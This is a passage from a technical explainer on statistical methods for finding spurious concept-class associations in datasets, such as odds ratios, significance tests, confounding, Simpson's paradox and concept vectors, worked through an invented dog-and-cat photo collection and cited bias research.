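Additive smoothing keeps the rare concepts but makes their scores less extreme by adding a small number, often 0.5, to each cell of the two-by-two table. The frisbee counts of 4 dogs and 0 cats become 4.5 and 0.5, and the odds ratio falls from infinity to 9.0. The logarithm of this, the log odds ratio, is 2.20. The log odds ratio for grass stays at 1.69, because adding 0.5 barely changes counts in the hundreds.

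The frisbee therefore still ranks above grass. Adding 1 to each cell would put it just below grass, at 1.61, and adding 0.1 would put it far above, at 3.71, so the order depends on the constant the analyst chooses.

Monroe and colleagues had the same trouble when they compared how often Democrats and Republicans used each word in US Senate speeches on abortion in 1999 and 2000. Ranking by the difference in proportions favoured very common words, such as "to" for Democrats and "the" for Republicans. Ranking by the log odds ratio favoured obscure words, such as forms of "bankruptcy" and "Chinese", even after smoothing.

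### An interval around the score

The log odds ratio has a standard error, a measure of how much the score would vary from sample to sample. It comes from the same four counts, here called a, b, c and d:

standard error = √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d).

The score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval. If the counts are large enough, about 95% of intervals computed this way contain the true value.

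| Concept | Log odds ratio | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 0 | 0.07 | −0.13 to 0.13 |
| Grass | 1.69 | 0.06 | 1.57 to 1.81 |
| Frisbee (0.5 added to each cell) | 2.20 | 1.49 | −0.72 to 5.12 |

The smallest cell dominates the standard error. For the frisbee, the count of 0.5 cats contributes 2 of the 2.22 under the square root. As an odds ratio, the frisbee's interval runs from about 0.5 to 167, so the data are compatible with anything from a mild link to cats to a very strong link to dogs, and there is too little data to tell which is right. Fur's interval is narrow and lies around 0 on the log scale, which shows that fur has little or no association with either animal.

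Dividing the score by its standard error gives a z-score, which is 28 for grass and 1.5 for the frisbee. When Monroe and colleagues ranked the Senate words this way, the lists reflected the actual dispute much better. Republicans spoke about the baby and the details of the procedure, and Democrats about women and their right to choose. A few very common words, including "the" and "of", still ranked too high.

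In *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021) derive a similar interval for the PMI gap that Aka and colleagues used. The gap is the logarithm of P(concept | group A) / P(concept | group B). If the concept is rare in both groups, its probability is almost the same as its odds, so the gap is close to the log odds ratio. The gap's standard error is then approximately √(1/n_A + 1/n_B), where n_A and n_B are the number of times the concept occurs with groups A and B. In English Wikipedia, the gap for "nurse" between female words such as "she" and male words such as "he" was 1.316, which means "nurse" was 3.73 times as likely to occur near the female words.

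The approximation is good for the frisbee but poor for grass, which is in 32% of the dog photographs. The PMI gap for grass is ln 4 = 1.39, while the log odds ratio is 1.69. The formula also gives a standard error of at least 1 for a label that occurs with "man" only once, so the true ratio could easily be seven times larger or smaller than the measured one.

The revised version of the paper, *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* (2023), reports a statistically significant gender gap in Wikipedia for the word "nurture" but not for its rarer synonym "nourish". Someone who tested only "nourish" could not tell whether the bias was absent or the data insufficient. To address this, the paper proposes counting all the relevant synonyms and word forms together.

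These intervals measure only how much the result might change with another sample of text. The revised paper compares them with a test often used for scores based on word vectors, which shuffles the words in the "female" and "male" lists to measure how much the result depends on the particular words chosen. In a set of names that both men and women have, most names showed a gap according to the PMI intervals, but only one did according to the shuffling test. A narrow PMI interval therefore doesn't guarantee that another list of gendered words would give the same answer.

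### Dunning's likelihood-ratio test

A significance test computes a p-value, the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no association. Many tests calculate it by assuming that counts follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. Dunning (1993), in *Accurate Methods for the Statistics of Surprise and Coincidence*, showed that this assumption fails badly for rare events. If a word occurs on average 0.01 times per 100 words of text, the chance of seeing it at least once in 100 words is about 1 in 100. The normal approximation underestimates this chance by a factor of about 4 × 10²⁰.

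Dunning's alternative compares how well two explanations fit the data. In one, the concept has the same rate p in both classes, and in the other each class has its own rate, p₁ or p₂. If the concept appears in k₁ of the n₁ dog photographs and k₂ of the n₂ cat photographs, the statistic is

G² = 2 [ln L(p₁, k₁, n₁) + ln L(p₂, k₂, n₂) − ln L(p, k₁, n₁) − ln L(p, k₂, n₂)],

where L(p, k, n) = pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, p₁ = k₁/n₁, p₂ = k₂/n₂ and p is the rate in both classes together. Without an association, G² exceeds 3.84 in about 5% of samples, provided that the counts are not too small. It is 952 for grass and 0 for fur.

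Dunning tried the G² statistic on about 32,000 words of financial text from a Swiss bank, looking for neighbouring words that belong together. The older chi-squared test ranked pairs that occurred only once, such as "poultry farms", at the top. G² ranked "the Swiss", which occurred 110 times, first and "mineral water" fourth. Dunning judged the G² list better by intuition, without a reference list to check it against, but 2,682 of the 2,693 pairs were too rare for the chi-squared test to be valid.

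G² can also mislead when counts are small. For the frisbee it is 5.5, which gives a p-value of 0.02, although the exact probability of all four photographs falling in the same class is 1/8. The chi-squared statistic gives a p-value of 0.05, which is closer but still too low. Moore recommends Fisher's exact test, which adds up the probabilities of the observed table and all more extreme ones without approximation. On the parliamentary data it took only 16% more computing time. Estimates based on likelihood ratios understated the share of accidental word pairs at most thresholds, by up to a factor of eight.

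### Shrinking towards a background collection

Adding 0.5 to every cell treats all concepts alike, whether they are common or rare. Monroe and colleagues propose using what is already known about each word's frequency. They add imaginary occurrences to both parties' counts, in proportion to how often the word occurs in Senate speeches on all topics. "The" gets many and "nuclear" gets few. In statistical terms this is an informative Dirichlet prior, a starting assumption about the frequencies of all the words, which the data then modify. The log odds ratio for a word becomes

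ln [(y₁ + α) / (n₁ + α₀ − y₁ − α)] − ln [(y₂ + α) / (n₂ + α₀ − y₂ − α)],

where y₁ and y₂ are the word's counts in the two groups, n₁ and n₂ are the groups' total counts, α is the number of imaginary occurrences of the word, and α₀ is the total for all words. The larger α₀ is, the more evidence it takes to move a score away from 0.

For the photographs, each concept can be treated as either present or absent. Suppose grass and frisbees are as common in a large background collection as in the invented one, and the analyst gives the background collection the weight of 5,000 photographs per class. This adds 1,000 photographs with grass and 2 with a frisbee to each class. The log odds ratio falls from 1.69 to 0.77 for grass and from infinity to 1.10 for the frisbee.

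The frisbee still scores higher, because the prior has shrunk both concepts in proportion to their frequency. Dividing by the standard errors reverses the order, with z-scores of 21 for grass and 1.3 for the frisbee. Shrinkage alone would have been enough if frisbees had been common in the background collection. If they had appeared in 1% of its photographs, the prior would have added 50 to the frisbee count in each class, and the four extra dogs would have given a score of only 0.08.

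The analyst again has to choose how much weight to give the background collection. A heavy prior suppresses chance associations but also understates real ones, as the score for grass shows. It is therefore safer to rank by the shrunken scores and report the unshrunken association with its interval.

### Testing thousands of concepts

If 20,000 concepts with no association to a class are tested, about 1,000 will have p-values below 0.05, even if all of them are common enough for the test to work properly. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false positives below 5%.

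Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, combine this correction with a z-test to find single words that predict a label, all of which they regard as spurious in tasks that require understanding language. For a word that occurs n times, with a share p̂ of those occurrences under the label,

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n),

where p₀ is the share expected without an association. In SNLI, which has three labels, p₀ is 1/3. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words at a level of 0.01, so a word needed a z-score of about 5 to count as an artifact. A word with 100 occurrences reaches this if 57% of them fall under one label, and a word with 10,000 occurrences if 36% do. A ranking by PMI would ignore this difference.

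With 20,000 concepts and a significance level of 0.05, the corrected threshold is 0.05 / 20,000 = 0.0000025. If a concept appears in n photographs, all from one of two balanced classes, its exact p-value is 2^(1−n), which first falls below this threshold at n = 20. The one-sided z-test is an approximation and requires 21 photographs. The frisbee would have to appear in at least 16 more photographs, all with dogs, to reach significance.

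The number of occurrences required depends on the size of the class. *CKBP v2* (Fang, Do and colleagues, 2023) applied the same test to a collection of commonsense statements, about 22% of them labelled plausible. It ignored words with fewer than 20 occurrences, on the grounds that they could not be statistically significant, and found 83 artifacts among 3,852 words. But by an exact calculation, a word that occurs only in plausible statements needs 9 occurrences to pass the paper's significance threshold, while one that occurs only in implausible statements needs more than 50. The 20-occurrence cut-off protects against the errors of the normal approximation at small counts, but it may also have hidden some real artifacts.

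Bonferroni is strict because it guards against a single false alarm in the whole search. An audit can often tolerate a few, since a person will look at the flagged concepts anyway. Controlling the false discovery rate limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged concepts. Valentini and colleagues use the standard procedure for this, which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than

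rank × 0.05 / number of tests.

The procedure flags every concept up to that rank. If 400 of the 20,000 concepts had p-values of 0.001 or less, the threshold would be at least 400 × 0.05 / 20,000 = 0.001, which is 400 times as lenient as Bonferroni. A concept found in only one class would then need 11 occurrences. About 20 of the 400 flagged concepts would probably be false positives, and the procedure cannot identify which ones. This seems acceptable for a first screening, but Bonferroni is better for a claim about one particular concept picked from the list.

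### Significant but trivial

Large datasets have the opposite problem, because almost any departure from the baseline becomes significant. For example, a concept might appear in a million photographs, 50.3% of which contain dogs. Its z-score is 6, which passes the Bonferroni threshold for 20,000 tests, but its lift is only 1.006.

Gardner and colleagues explain why such small deviations are bound to appear. They model a biased data collector who discards a fraction r of the examples in which a certain word occurs with one of two labels. The share of the word's remaining occurrences that have the other label then rises from 1/2 to 1/(2 − r), and collecting more data in the same way does not lower it. With r = 0.02, the share is 50.5%. Such a word would need about 200,000 occurrences to reach the Bonferroni threshold for 20,000 tests, but a large enough dataset will contain that many.

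Ranking by z-score or G² therefore favours common concepts, much as ranking by PMI favours rare ones. Moore shows that G² equals twice the number of observations times the mutual information, which is an average of PMI over all four cells of the table. If every photograph appeared ten times, G² for grass would rise from 952 to about 9,500, but the association would be no stronger. The phrase "in the", which had the highest LMI for contradiction in SNLI because it is common, also has a high z-score, about 33. A phrase that occurred 400 times, always in contradictions, would score only 28.

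Gardner and colleagues argue that slight associations still matter. They found that "for" and "to" had the highest z-scores for the neutral label, mainly because the words were common. They also gave trained models single-word inputs, comparing the 50 words with the highest z-scores for each label with the 50 lowest. A model trained on SNLI assigned the label a probability that was, on average, 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the high-scoring words. The difference was only 2 points for a model trained on a dataset about a hundredth of the size. However, the 50 high-scoring words may include strong associations as well as slight ones, so the averages don't show that a slight association is enough to change a model's predictions. Gardner and colleagues also caution that a model may treat a word differently in a full sentence.

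A strong association in a moderate sample can have the same p-value as a weak one in a huge sample, so an audit should report the size of the association together with its interval. UCREL's *Log-likelihood and effect size calculator*, an online tool from Lancaster University for comparing word counts, gives both a significance statistic and a measure of size. An audit can also rank concepts by the end of the interval closest to 0, which means no association, and score a concept 0 if its interval includes 0. Grass would then score 1.57, the frisbee 0, and the concept with a million photographs almost 0.

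### Photographs that are not independent

All these formulas assume that the photographs are independent, and near-duplicate images break this assumption. If one family photographed its dog with a frisbee 20 times in an afternoon, the frisbee would pass the Bonferroni threshold even though all the evidence came from one dog. Near-duplicates may also explain why the leash and the frisbee appear in the same four photographs. That overlap is very unlikely to arise by chance, but all four photographs may have been taken on one walk in the park.

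Duplicates also make the intervals for common concepts too narrow. If the 10,000 photographs were 2,000 different pictures with five copies each, the standard error for grass would be 0.13 instead of 0.06. The score would still be 1.69, so a reader couldn't detect the problem from the table.

Text has similar repetitions. Gardner and colleagues count every appearance of a word separately, so a word that appears three times in one sentence pair is counted three times with the same label. In the Senate speeches, "bankruptcy" was linked to a Democratic senator's amendment to stop protesters at abortion clinics from using bankruptcy to avoid fines. A single debate like this can produce many mentions of a word.

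Removing near-duplicates before counting helps, but it can miss photographs from the same session that share a lawn, a dog and a photographer without looking alike. If the source of each photograph is known, the analyst can count sessions instead of photographs. The analyst can also repeatedly draw whole sessions at random, with replacement, and recompute the score each time. The spread of these scores gives an interval that allows for the repetition within sessions.

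### Why the highest scores are too high

Selecting the highest scores from thousands also favors those inflated by chance. Suppose that 1,000 concepts each appear in 100 photographs, and that the true share of dogs is 60% for each concept. The observed shares will typically vary by about 5 percentage points either way, and the highest will be around 75%. Reporting that concept as the strongest association would correctly link it with dogs but overstate their share by about 15 percentage points. A stricter significance threshold makes the exaggeration worse, because only the most inflated estimates pass it.

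Re-estimating the scores on held-out data, meaning photographs not used in the selection, removes this error. If each of the 2,500 accidentally associated concepts from the start of this section appeared in four new photographs, only about 156 would again appear exclusively with the same animal. Across all 2,500, the average share of photographs showing that animal would fall from 100% to 50%.

Without new data, the analyst can split the collection in half, choose the concepts using one half and measure them on the other. Halving the data increases the standard errors by about 40%. That hardly matters for grass, but each half would contain only about two frisbees. Photographs from the same session have to stay in the same half, because otherwise chance associations in the first half would reappear in the second.

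## Concepts confounded with other concepts

Held-out photographs can be used to identify associations that arose by chance, but not those produced or distorted by a confounder, a third variable linked to both the concept and the class. For example, grass and dog may be associated only because grass grows outdoors and most of the outdoor photographs show dogs. Being outdoors would then be the confounder, and the association would still appear in held-out photographs. Its odds ratio of 5.4 already has a narrow interval, and a larger collection would only make the interval narrower. Lift, nPMI and the odds ratio cannot reveal the confounder, because they are calculated from four counts that don't record the setting.

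### Splitting the table by setting

Stratifying the photographs, which means splitting them into groups by a third variable, gives one table for outdoor scenes and one for indoor scenes.

| | Dogs | Cats | Share of dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoors, grass | 1,600 | 400 | 80% |
| Outdoors, no grass | 1,600 | 400 | 80% |
| Indoors, grass | 0 | 0 | – |
| Indoors, no grass | 1,800 | 4,200 | 30% |

In outdoor photographs, the odds that the animal is a dog are 4 with or without grass, so the odds ratio is 1. The overall odds ratio is 5.4 because three quarters of the photographs without grass are indoor scenes, where cats outnumber dogs.

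Mantel and Haenszel published a method in 1959 for combining the odds ratios from several such tables into one:

OR = Σ(aᵢdᵢ / nᵢ) / Σ(bᵢcᵢ / nᵢ).

For each setting i, aᵢ and bᵢ are the numbers of dog and cat photographs with grass, cᵢ and dᵢ are the numbers without it, and nᵢ is the total. The outdoor photographs add 1,600 × 400 / 4,000 = 160 to the numerator and 400 × 1,600 / 4,000 = 160 to the denominator. The indoor photographs add 0 to both, so the estimate is 160 / 160 = 1.

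The odds ratio between outdoors and dog is 9.3 both in the whole collection and among the photographs without grass. Grass therefore does not account for the link between the outdoor setting and dogs, although the setting does account for the link between grass and dogs.

The estimate of 1 comes entirely from the outdoor photographs, which are 40% of the collection. The data can't show whether grass would be associated with dogs indoors, for example on artificial turf. According to *Analysis of multicenter clinical trials with very low event rates*, this kind of exclusion can lower statistical power and bias the result when it affects many participants.

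Fidler and Nagelkerke (2013), in *The Mantel-Haenszel Procedure Revisited*, point out two more limits. The method needs a small number of distinct groups, and a single adjusted odds ratio makes most sense when the true odds ratio is the same in all of them. If the true odds ratio were 3 in parks and 1/3 on beaches, the combined estimate could be 1, which would hide both associations. For confounders with many values, analysts often use logistic regression, which predicts the class from the concept and the confounders together.

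Adjustment rarely removes an association as completely as it does for grass. In a survey of 1,756 Americans, Fidler and Nagelkerke found an odds ratio of 1.72 between smoking and antibodies to a sexually transmitted virus. Adjusting for age, gender, ethnicity and sexual history lowered it to 1.55. They note that the remaining association may come from something the survey did not measure, such as people's social networks. The same caution applies to photographs, because an analyst can adjust only for labelled concepts.

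### Simpson's paradox

An association can also reverse direction when the data are split, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. Bonovas and Piovani (2023), in *Simpson’s Paradox in Clinical Research*, trace the observation to Karl Pearson in 1899 and Udny Yule in 1903, before Edward Simpson's paper of 1951. A well-known case concerns admissions to graduate school at Berkeley, for which *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* gives simplified figures:

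| | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Faculty A | 820 of 900 (91%) | 680 of 700 (97%) |
| Faculty B | 20 of 100 (20%) | 100 of 300 (33%) |
| Both | 840 of 1,000 (84%) | 780 of 1,000 (78%) |

Each faculty admitted a larger share of women than of men, but more women applied to the faculty that rejected most applicants. The odds ratio of admission for men compared with women is 1.48 when the faculties are combined and 0.38 when adjusted for faculty with the Mantel–Haenszel method.

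A small change to the invented collection would produce a similar reversal. Suppose that dogs appeared in 1,500 of the 2,000 outdoor photographs with grass and in 1,700 of the 2,000 outdoor photographs without it. The odds ratio for grass and dog would be 3.9 overall but 0.53 outdoors. An audit based on the overall odds ratio would list grass as a sign of dog, although it would be a sign of cat among outdoor photographs.

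The phi coefficient gives a quick check for this. It is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two yes-or-no properties, and it runs from −1 to 1:

φ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)].

In the original collection, φ is 0.30 for grass and dog, 0.49 for outdoors and dog, and 0.61 for grass and outdoors. The product of the last two is 0.49 × 0.61 = 0.30, which equals the association between grass and dog, so adjusting for outdoors leaves no association between them. A smaller product would leave some of the association, while a larger one would make the adjusted correlation negative.

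*Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* gives three φ coefficients for a study of kidney-stone surgery. One type of surgery succeeded in 83% of cases and the other in 78%, so the φ between type of surgery and success was 0.06. Stone size had a φ of 0.20 with success and 0.52 with type of surgery. The product of these two coefficients is 0.10, which is larger than 0.06, so the surgery that looked better overall does worse after controlling for stone size.

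### What adjustment answers

The adjusted odds ratio of 1 means that grass gives no further information about the animal to someone who knows the setting. Answering "dog" outdoors and "cat" indoors is right for 7,400 of the 10,000 photographs, and no rule that also uses grass can do better.

A trained classifier may still rely on grass. It receives pixels without a label for the setting, and a patch of green may be the easiest evidence that a photograph was taken outdoors. The classifier could then mistake a cat on a lawn for a dog, even though grass has no independent association with dogs. Grass therefore stays on the list of concepts to test on the model.

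Whether to adjust depends on how the association arose. If some photographers worked in parks and also preferred dogs, the setting is a confounder, and the adjusted figure of 1 is the right estimate of how much dogs themselves have to do with grass. But if dogs are outdoors because people walk them, the setting is part of how dogs lead to grass, and adjusting for it removes the effect the analyst wanted to measure. Both explanations fit the same counts. Arah (2008), in *The role of causal reasoning in understanding Simpson's paradox, Lord's paradox*, argues for this reason that choosing between the adjusted and unadjusted figures is a causal question, which statistical criteria cannot settle.

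### Associations created by selection

Suppose a website has 4,000 photographs: 1,000 of dogs on grass, 1,000 of dogs elsewhere, 1,000 of cats on grass and 1,000 of cats elsewhere. The odds ratio between grass and dog is 1. An editor building a dataset finds the photographs of cats without grass dull and discards 80% of them.

| | Dogs | Cats | Share of dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
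| No grass | 1,000 | 200 | 83% |

The odds ratio is now 0.2, so grass is now associated with cats. Both the animal and the grass influenced whether the editor kept a photograph, so being in the dataset is a common effect of the class and the concept. Selecting cases by a common effect can create an association between its causes.

Selection multiplies the odds ratio by

(share of dogs on grass kept × share of cats elsewhere kept) / (share of cats on grass kept × share of dogs elsewhere kept).

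Here that is (1 × 0.2) / (1 × 1) = 0.2. If the editor had selected by animal alone or by grass alone, the shares would have cancelled and the odds ratio would have stayed at 1.

The biased data collector in Gardner and colleagues' model also selects examples by concept and class together. They suggest that recruiting more annotators would help if their biases differed, because these would partly cancel out. Biases from shared instructions or from society at large would remain. Stratifying doesn't help, since the rejected examples are no longer in the data.

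An analyst can create the same problem by adjusting for too much. If the website had kept all 4,000 photographs and marked the editor's choices as "featured", the odds ratio would be 1 across all of them and 0.2 among the featured ones. An analyst who stratified by that mark would find an association, though the unadjusted table correctly shows none. Fidler and Nagelkerke also caution that adjusting for variables that only look like confounders can lead to wrong causal conclusions.

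### Confounded concept labels

A confounder can also affect the concept labels. Bahadori and Heckerman (2020), in *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, studied this in 11,788 pictures of 200 bird species, which annotators had labeled for 312 concepts such as "green back". In one picture, the light and reflections made a pelagic cormorant look green, and the annotator marked its back as definitely green, although the species' average score for that concept was only 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the lighting affected both the picture and the label, a model trained on such labels could learn to treat the lighting as a property of the bird.

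Their model treats each concept label as a sum:

label = part determined by the species + part due to the confounder + noise.

If the confounder is independent of the species, averaging the labels over each species' pictures turns the last two parts into a constant. Bahadori and Heckerman therefore replaced every label with its species average, trained a network to predict these averages from the pictures, and trained a second model to predict the species from the predicted concepts. The species serves as an instrumental variable, which is related to the concept but not to the confounder.

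With this change, the model's top five guesses included the correct species for 49.3% of test pictures, up from 39.5%. For some ivory gulls whose back colour the annotators could not judge, the label for "green back" was 0.5, and the new model predicted 0.08. But some of the gain in accuracy may simply be because all birds of one species now have identical concept labels, so learning to predict the labels is close to learning to recognise the species.

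The method would not help with grass. Outdoor scenes make up 64% of the dog photographs and 16% of the cat photographs, so the confounder is not independent of the class. Averaging would give every dog photograph a grass score of 0.32 and every cat photograph 0.08. This preserves the whole difference of 0.24 and also gives a nonzero grass score to photographs of dogs on sofas.

### Finding pairs of concepts in captions

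An analyst has to know that a confounding concept is present before adjusting for it. *Common Sense Bias Modeling for Classification Tasks* (Zhang, Fryer and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, common-sense bias discovery, that finds candidates in image captions. It extracts noun phrases from the captions, converts them to vectors that represent their meaning, and groups phrases with similar vectors, so "beaming smile" and "wide smile" become one concept. It then records which captions mention each concept and computes φ for every pair of concepts. A person reviews the strongest pairs and decides which are harmless.

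Zhang and colleagues judged the pair "mouth"/"smiling" harmless in face photographs. In MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, they judged "waves"/"ocean" harmless but "cat"/"couch" and "kite"/"people" spurious. People appear in 92.4% of the kite pictures, and a kite classifier was right on 97.9% of the kite pictures with people and 94.7% of those without. A television classifier was right on only 72.6% of pictures with a chair and no television.

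The φ for kites and people was only 0.10, despite the 92.4%, because φ stays low for rare concepts. Kites appear in about 2% of the collection, so if people appeared in half of it, φ could not exceed 0.14 even if every kite picture contained a person. In the invented collection, the frisbee has a φ of 0.02 with dog, so a reviewer who started at the top of the list might never reach the frisbee.

The score also depends on how finely the method divides the concepts. When Zhang and colleagues let the method merge phrases that were further apart in meaning, φ between "eyeglasses" and "man" rose from 0.06 to 0.18, partly because the eyeglasses group now included sunglasses. At a much looser setting, the method merged men and women into "people" and could no longer detect the association.

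Captions often leave things out, so Zhang and colleagues compared 20 caption concepts with the labels in MS-COCO. The correlation between captions and labels was 0.55 (95% interval 0.15 to 0.94) for the presence of a concept and 0.78 (0.42 to 1.0) for the strength of associations between concepts. They conclude that errors in individual captions matter less for the collection as a whole. This is plausible, but the comparison is weak evidence for it because the intervals overlap so much.

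The method examines only two concepts at a time, so it would report grass/dog, outdoors/dog and grass/outdoors as three separate findings. The reviewer would have to notice that the first follows from the other two.

### Which associations are spurious?

Even a perfectly adjusted score would not answer the reviewer's question, because the concept "muzzle" would still be associated with the class "dog" after any sensible adjustment, and "collar" might be too.

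For tasks that require understanding language, Gardner and colleagues argue that every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, so no one has to review each correlation. This includes the correlation between "amazing" and a positive film review. A competent reader doesn't judge a review by that word alone, because it can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence. In their view, the correlation reflects how often reviewers use the word in each kind of review, and a model that exploits it has learned something other than how words combine into meaning.

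The argument applies only if the purpose is to test understanding. Gardner and colleagues accept that the correlation is useful to someone who only wants to sort reviews accurately. They also make an exception in a task about whether a phrase belongs with a verb or a noun. There, "have … of" almost always goes with one of the answers, but they do not count this as an artifact because English grammar almost dictates it. Applying the rule therefore still requires someone who knows the language. The rule was also never meant for photographs, where a muzzle would count as spurious just as grass would.

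Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, object that the same reasoning applies to combinations of words. They give a training set of four reviews, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word appears once with each label, as Gardner and colleagues require, but a model can still memorise the pairs. It would then probably label "not very good" as positive, because it has learned that "very good" is positive. Also removing the correlations between pairs and labels would leave nothing to learn from these reviews. Schwartz and Stanovsky add that some correlations are worth keeping as default assumptions, for example that people are happy to receive a gift.

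In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) replies to Gardner and colleagues with a causal model of sentences such as "the pizza was delicious". In the model, the sentiment depends on the adjective and on whether the verb is negated, but not on the food. If reviewers mostly like pizza and dislike sushi, "pizza" will predict a positive label, even though replacing it with "sushi" would never change a review's label.

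Conversely, a word can affect the label without predicting it. If exactly half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones contain a negation, "delicious" occurs equally often in both and doesn't predict the label, but replacing it with "disgusting" would still reverse the sentiment.

The example also shows that a dataset without single-word correlations would be unusual, because people would have to write "wasn't delicious" as often as "was delicious". If half the reviews were positive, and 10% of the positive and 10% of the negative reviews contained a negation, 90% of the reviews with an adjective of praise would be positive.

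Eisenstein recommends focusing on words that predict the label even though changing them would not change the label. Applied to images, this test classes grass as spurious, as most people would expect, because a dog moved from a lawn to a pavement is still a dog. The test assumes that we know how a change would affect the label. Eisenstein doubts that anyone can write a complete causal model of language, and he argues that any meaningful definition of spuriousness requires domain knowledge. His test also cannot distinguish negation from an adjective that expresses sentiment, because changing either one changes the sentiment. Yet the link between negation and contradiction in SNLI is one of the correlations that first drew researchers to the problem.

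Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, deal with negation by using two probabilities from the study of causation:

- The probability of necessity is the chance that an example with the feature and the label would lose the label if the feature changed.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that an example with neither would gain the label if someone added the feature.

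The film title "Titanic" has zero probability of necessity and zero probability of sufficiency for a positive review, so a model should ignore it. "Not" has a high probability of necessity for contradiction and a low probability of sufficiency, so a model has to use it, but only together with the rest of the sentence. Joshi and colleagues call any feature spurious if it is not sufficient in every context, and they admit that this may include every feature in language. The division into irrelevant and necessary features is more useful than the label "spurious" because it specifies what a model should do with each. Estimating the probabilities is laborious, though, since people have to check the labels of the edited examples.

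Researchers usually have people look through a list of associations and remove the core concepts, as Zhang and colleagues do. This works well for concepts anyone can judge, such as grass and muzzles, but less well in medicine, where even specialists may not know whether a shadow on an X-ray is part of the disease or was produced by the scanner. Whether a concept is core also depends on the task. Grey hair is a reasonable clue to a person's age, but Zhang and colleagues treat it as spurious for recognising a receding hairline.

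A language model can sort a long list faster. *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used ChatGPT to label the concepts in texts, but deciding whether a concept belongs to a class is a different task. A model that has read many descriptions of dogs on lawns may connect dogs with grass for the same reason as the classifier, much as CLIP may connect beaches with turtles. It is probably safer to ask about the effect of a change, such as whether the animal would still be a dog without the grass, than to ask whether grass is related to dogs, which invites the model to repeat the association.

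Both kinds of reviewer also depend on the score that produced the list. If grass were associated with dogs in parks and equally strongly with cats in gardens, the two associations could cancel out in the score, and reviewers would never see the pair.

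## Scores computed from a model's activations

The scores in the previous sections require a record of which photographs show the concept. Scores computed from a model's activations need only a few dozen examples of the concept. The analyst measures how closely each photograph's activations match those of the examples, which doesn't require access to the model's training data. But a score of 0.6 no longer corresponds to a share of photographs, so a high score is harder to define. Some of the errors that baselines corrected in count-based scores also occur here in another form.

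### Concept vectors

A concept vector is a direction in a model's activation space that stands for a concept. The simplest kind is an average of examples, which Ahn and colleagues use in their tool, ESCAPE. To define "grass", a user selects a patch of grass cut from a photograph, and the tool adds the ten patches with the most similar activations. The user can then delete any that don't belong.

Another method subtracts the average for pictures without the concept:

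v = μ⁺ − μ⁻,

where μ⁺ is the average of the activations with the concept and μ⁻ the average without it. A third method uses the direction perpendicular to the boundary of a linear classifier, often called a probe, that separates the two sets.

Suppose a layer has only two activations and that, for the invented collection, the first is 1 outdoors and 0 indoors, and the second is 1 with grass and 0 without. The average for photographs with grass is (1, 1), because all of them are outdoors. Of the 8,000 photographs without grass, 2,000 are outdoors, so their average is (0.25, 0). The difference is (0.75, 1), or (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to a length of 1. Subtracting gives grass more weight than the outdoor setting, but the "grass" vector still has a large "outdoors" component.

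A probe can do better, because the 2,000 outdoor photographs without grass act as counterexamples. In this small layer, it could use the second activation alone. A real layer has thousands of activations, and the probe may be trained on perhaps a hundred pictures. Many boundaries then separate the two sets perfectly, but only some of them depend on grass.

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, list a variant that subtracts the average of all the pictures, μ, instead of only those without the concept. This choice of baseline made a difference to lift, but it has no effect here. If s is the share of pictures with the concept, then

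μ⁺ − μ = (1 − s) × (μ⁺ − μ⁻),

so the two vectors differ in length but not in direction. With grass in 20% of the photographs, the variant gives 0.8 × (0.75, 1) = (0.6, 0.8).

### Why raw cosines mislead

The usual way to score a photograph x against a concept vector c is cosine similarity,

cos(x, c) = (x · c) / (|x| |c|),

which is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

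Activations tend to have a lot in common whatever the photograph shows. For example, suppose the small layer has an extra activation that is always 10. A photograph of a cat on a sofa then has activations (10, 0, 0), and the average for photographs with grass is (10, 1, 1). The cosine between them is 0.99, although the first photograph has no grass. Many layers also replace negative activations with 0, so the cosine between two photographs' activations can't be negative.

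Subtracting the collection's average activation from each photograph's activation and from the concept vector removes the part they share. The cosine with the grass vector then becomes 1 for a photograph with grass, 0.32 for an outdoor photograph without grass and −0.89 for the photograph of the sofa.

Without this correction, some photographs can score high on every concept, because their activations lie close to the shared direction. Some concepts can score high on every photograph for the same reason. Both happen in this invented example:

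| Photograph | Fur | Grass | Cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: dog on grass | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| B: cat in a cage | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

When photographs are ranked by their cosine similarity with "cage", the dog on the lawn ranks above the cat in the cage. The highest-scoring concept for both photographs is "fur", which is correct but doesn't distinguish them.

A ranking by cosine similarity can also reflect something that merely appears alongside the concept. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a vector made from pictures of chief executives. The top three pictures showed pinstripes, probably because chief executives often wear pinstriped suits.

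### Gender bias in shuffled text

Frequency can distort cosines too. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues, 2023) showed this for word embeddings, which are vectors that an algorithm learns for each word from the words around it. A common measure of a word's gender bias is its average cosine with a list of female words, such as "she" and "daughter", minus its average cosine with a list of male words.

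In embeddings trained on about 1.7 billion words of English Wikipedia with either of two popular algorithms, GloVe and skip-gram with negative sampling, the most frequent words leaned male. With GloVe, the rarer words also leaned female. This pattern might have reflected Wikipedia itself, if common words really do appear more often in male contexts there.

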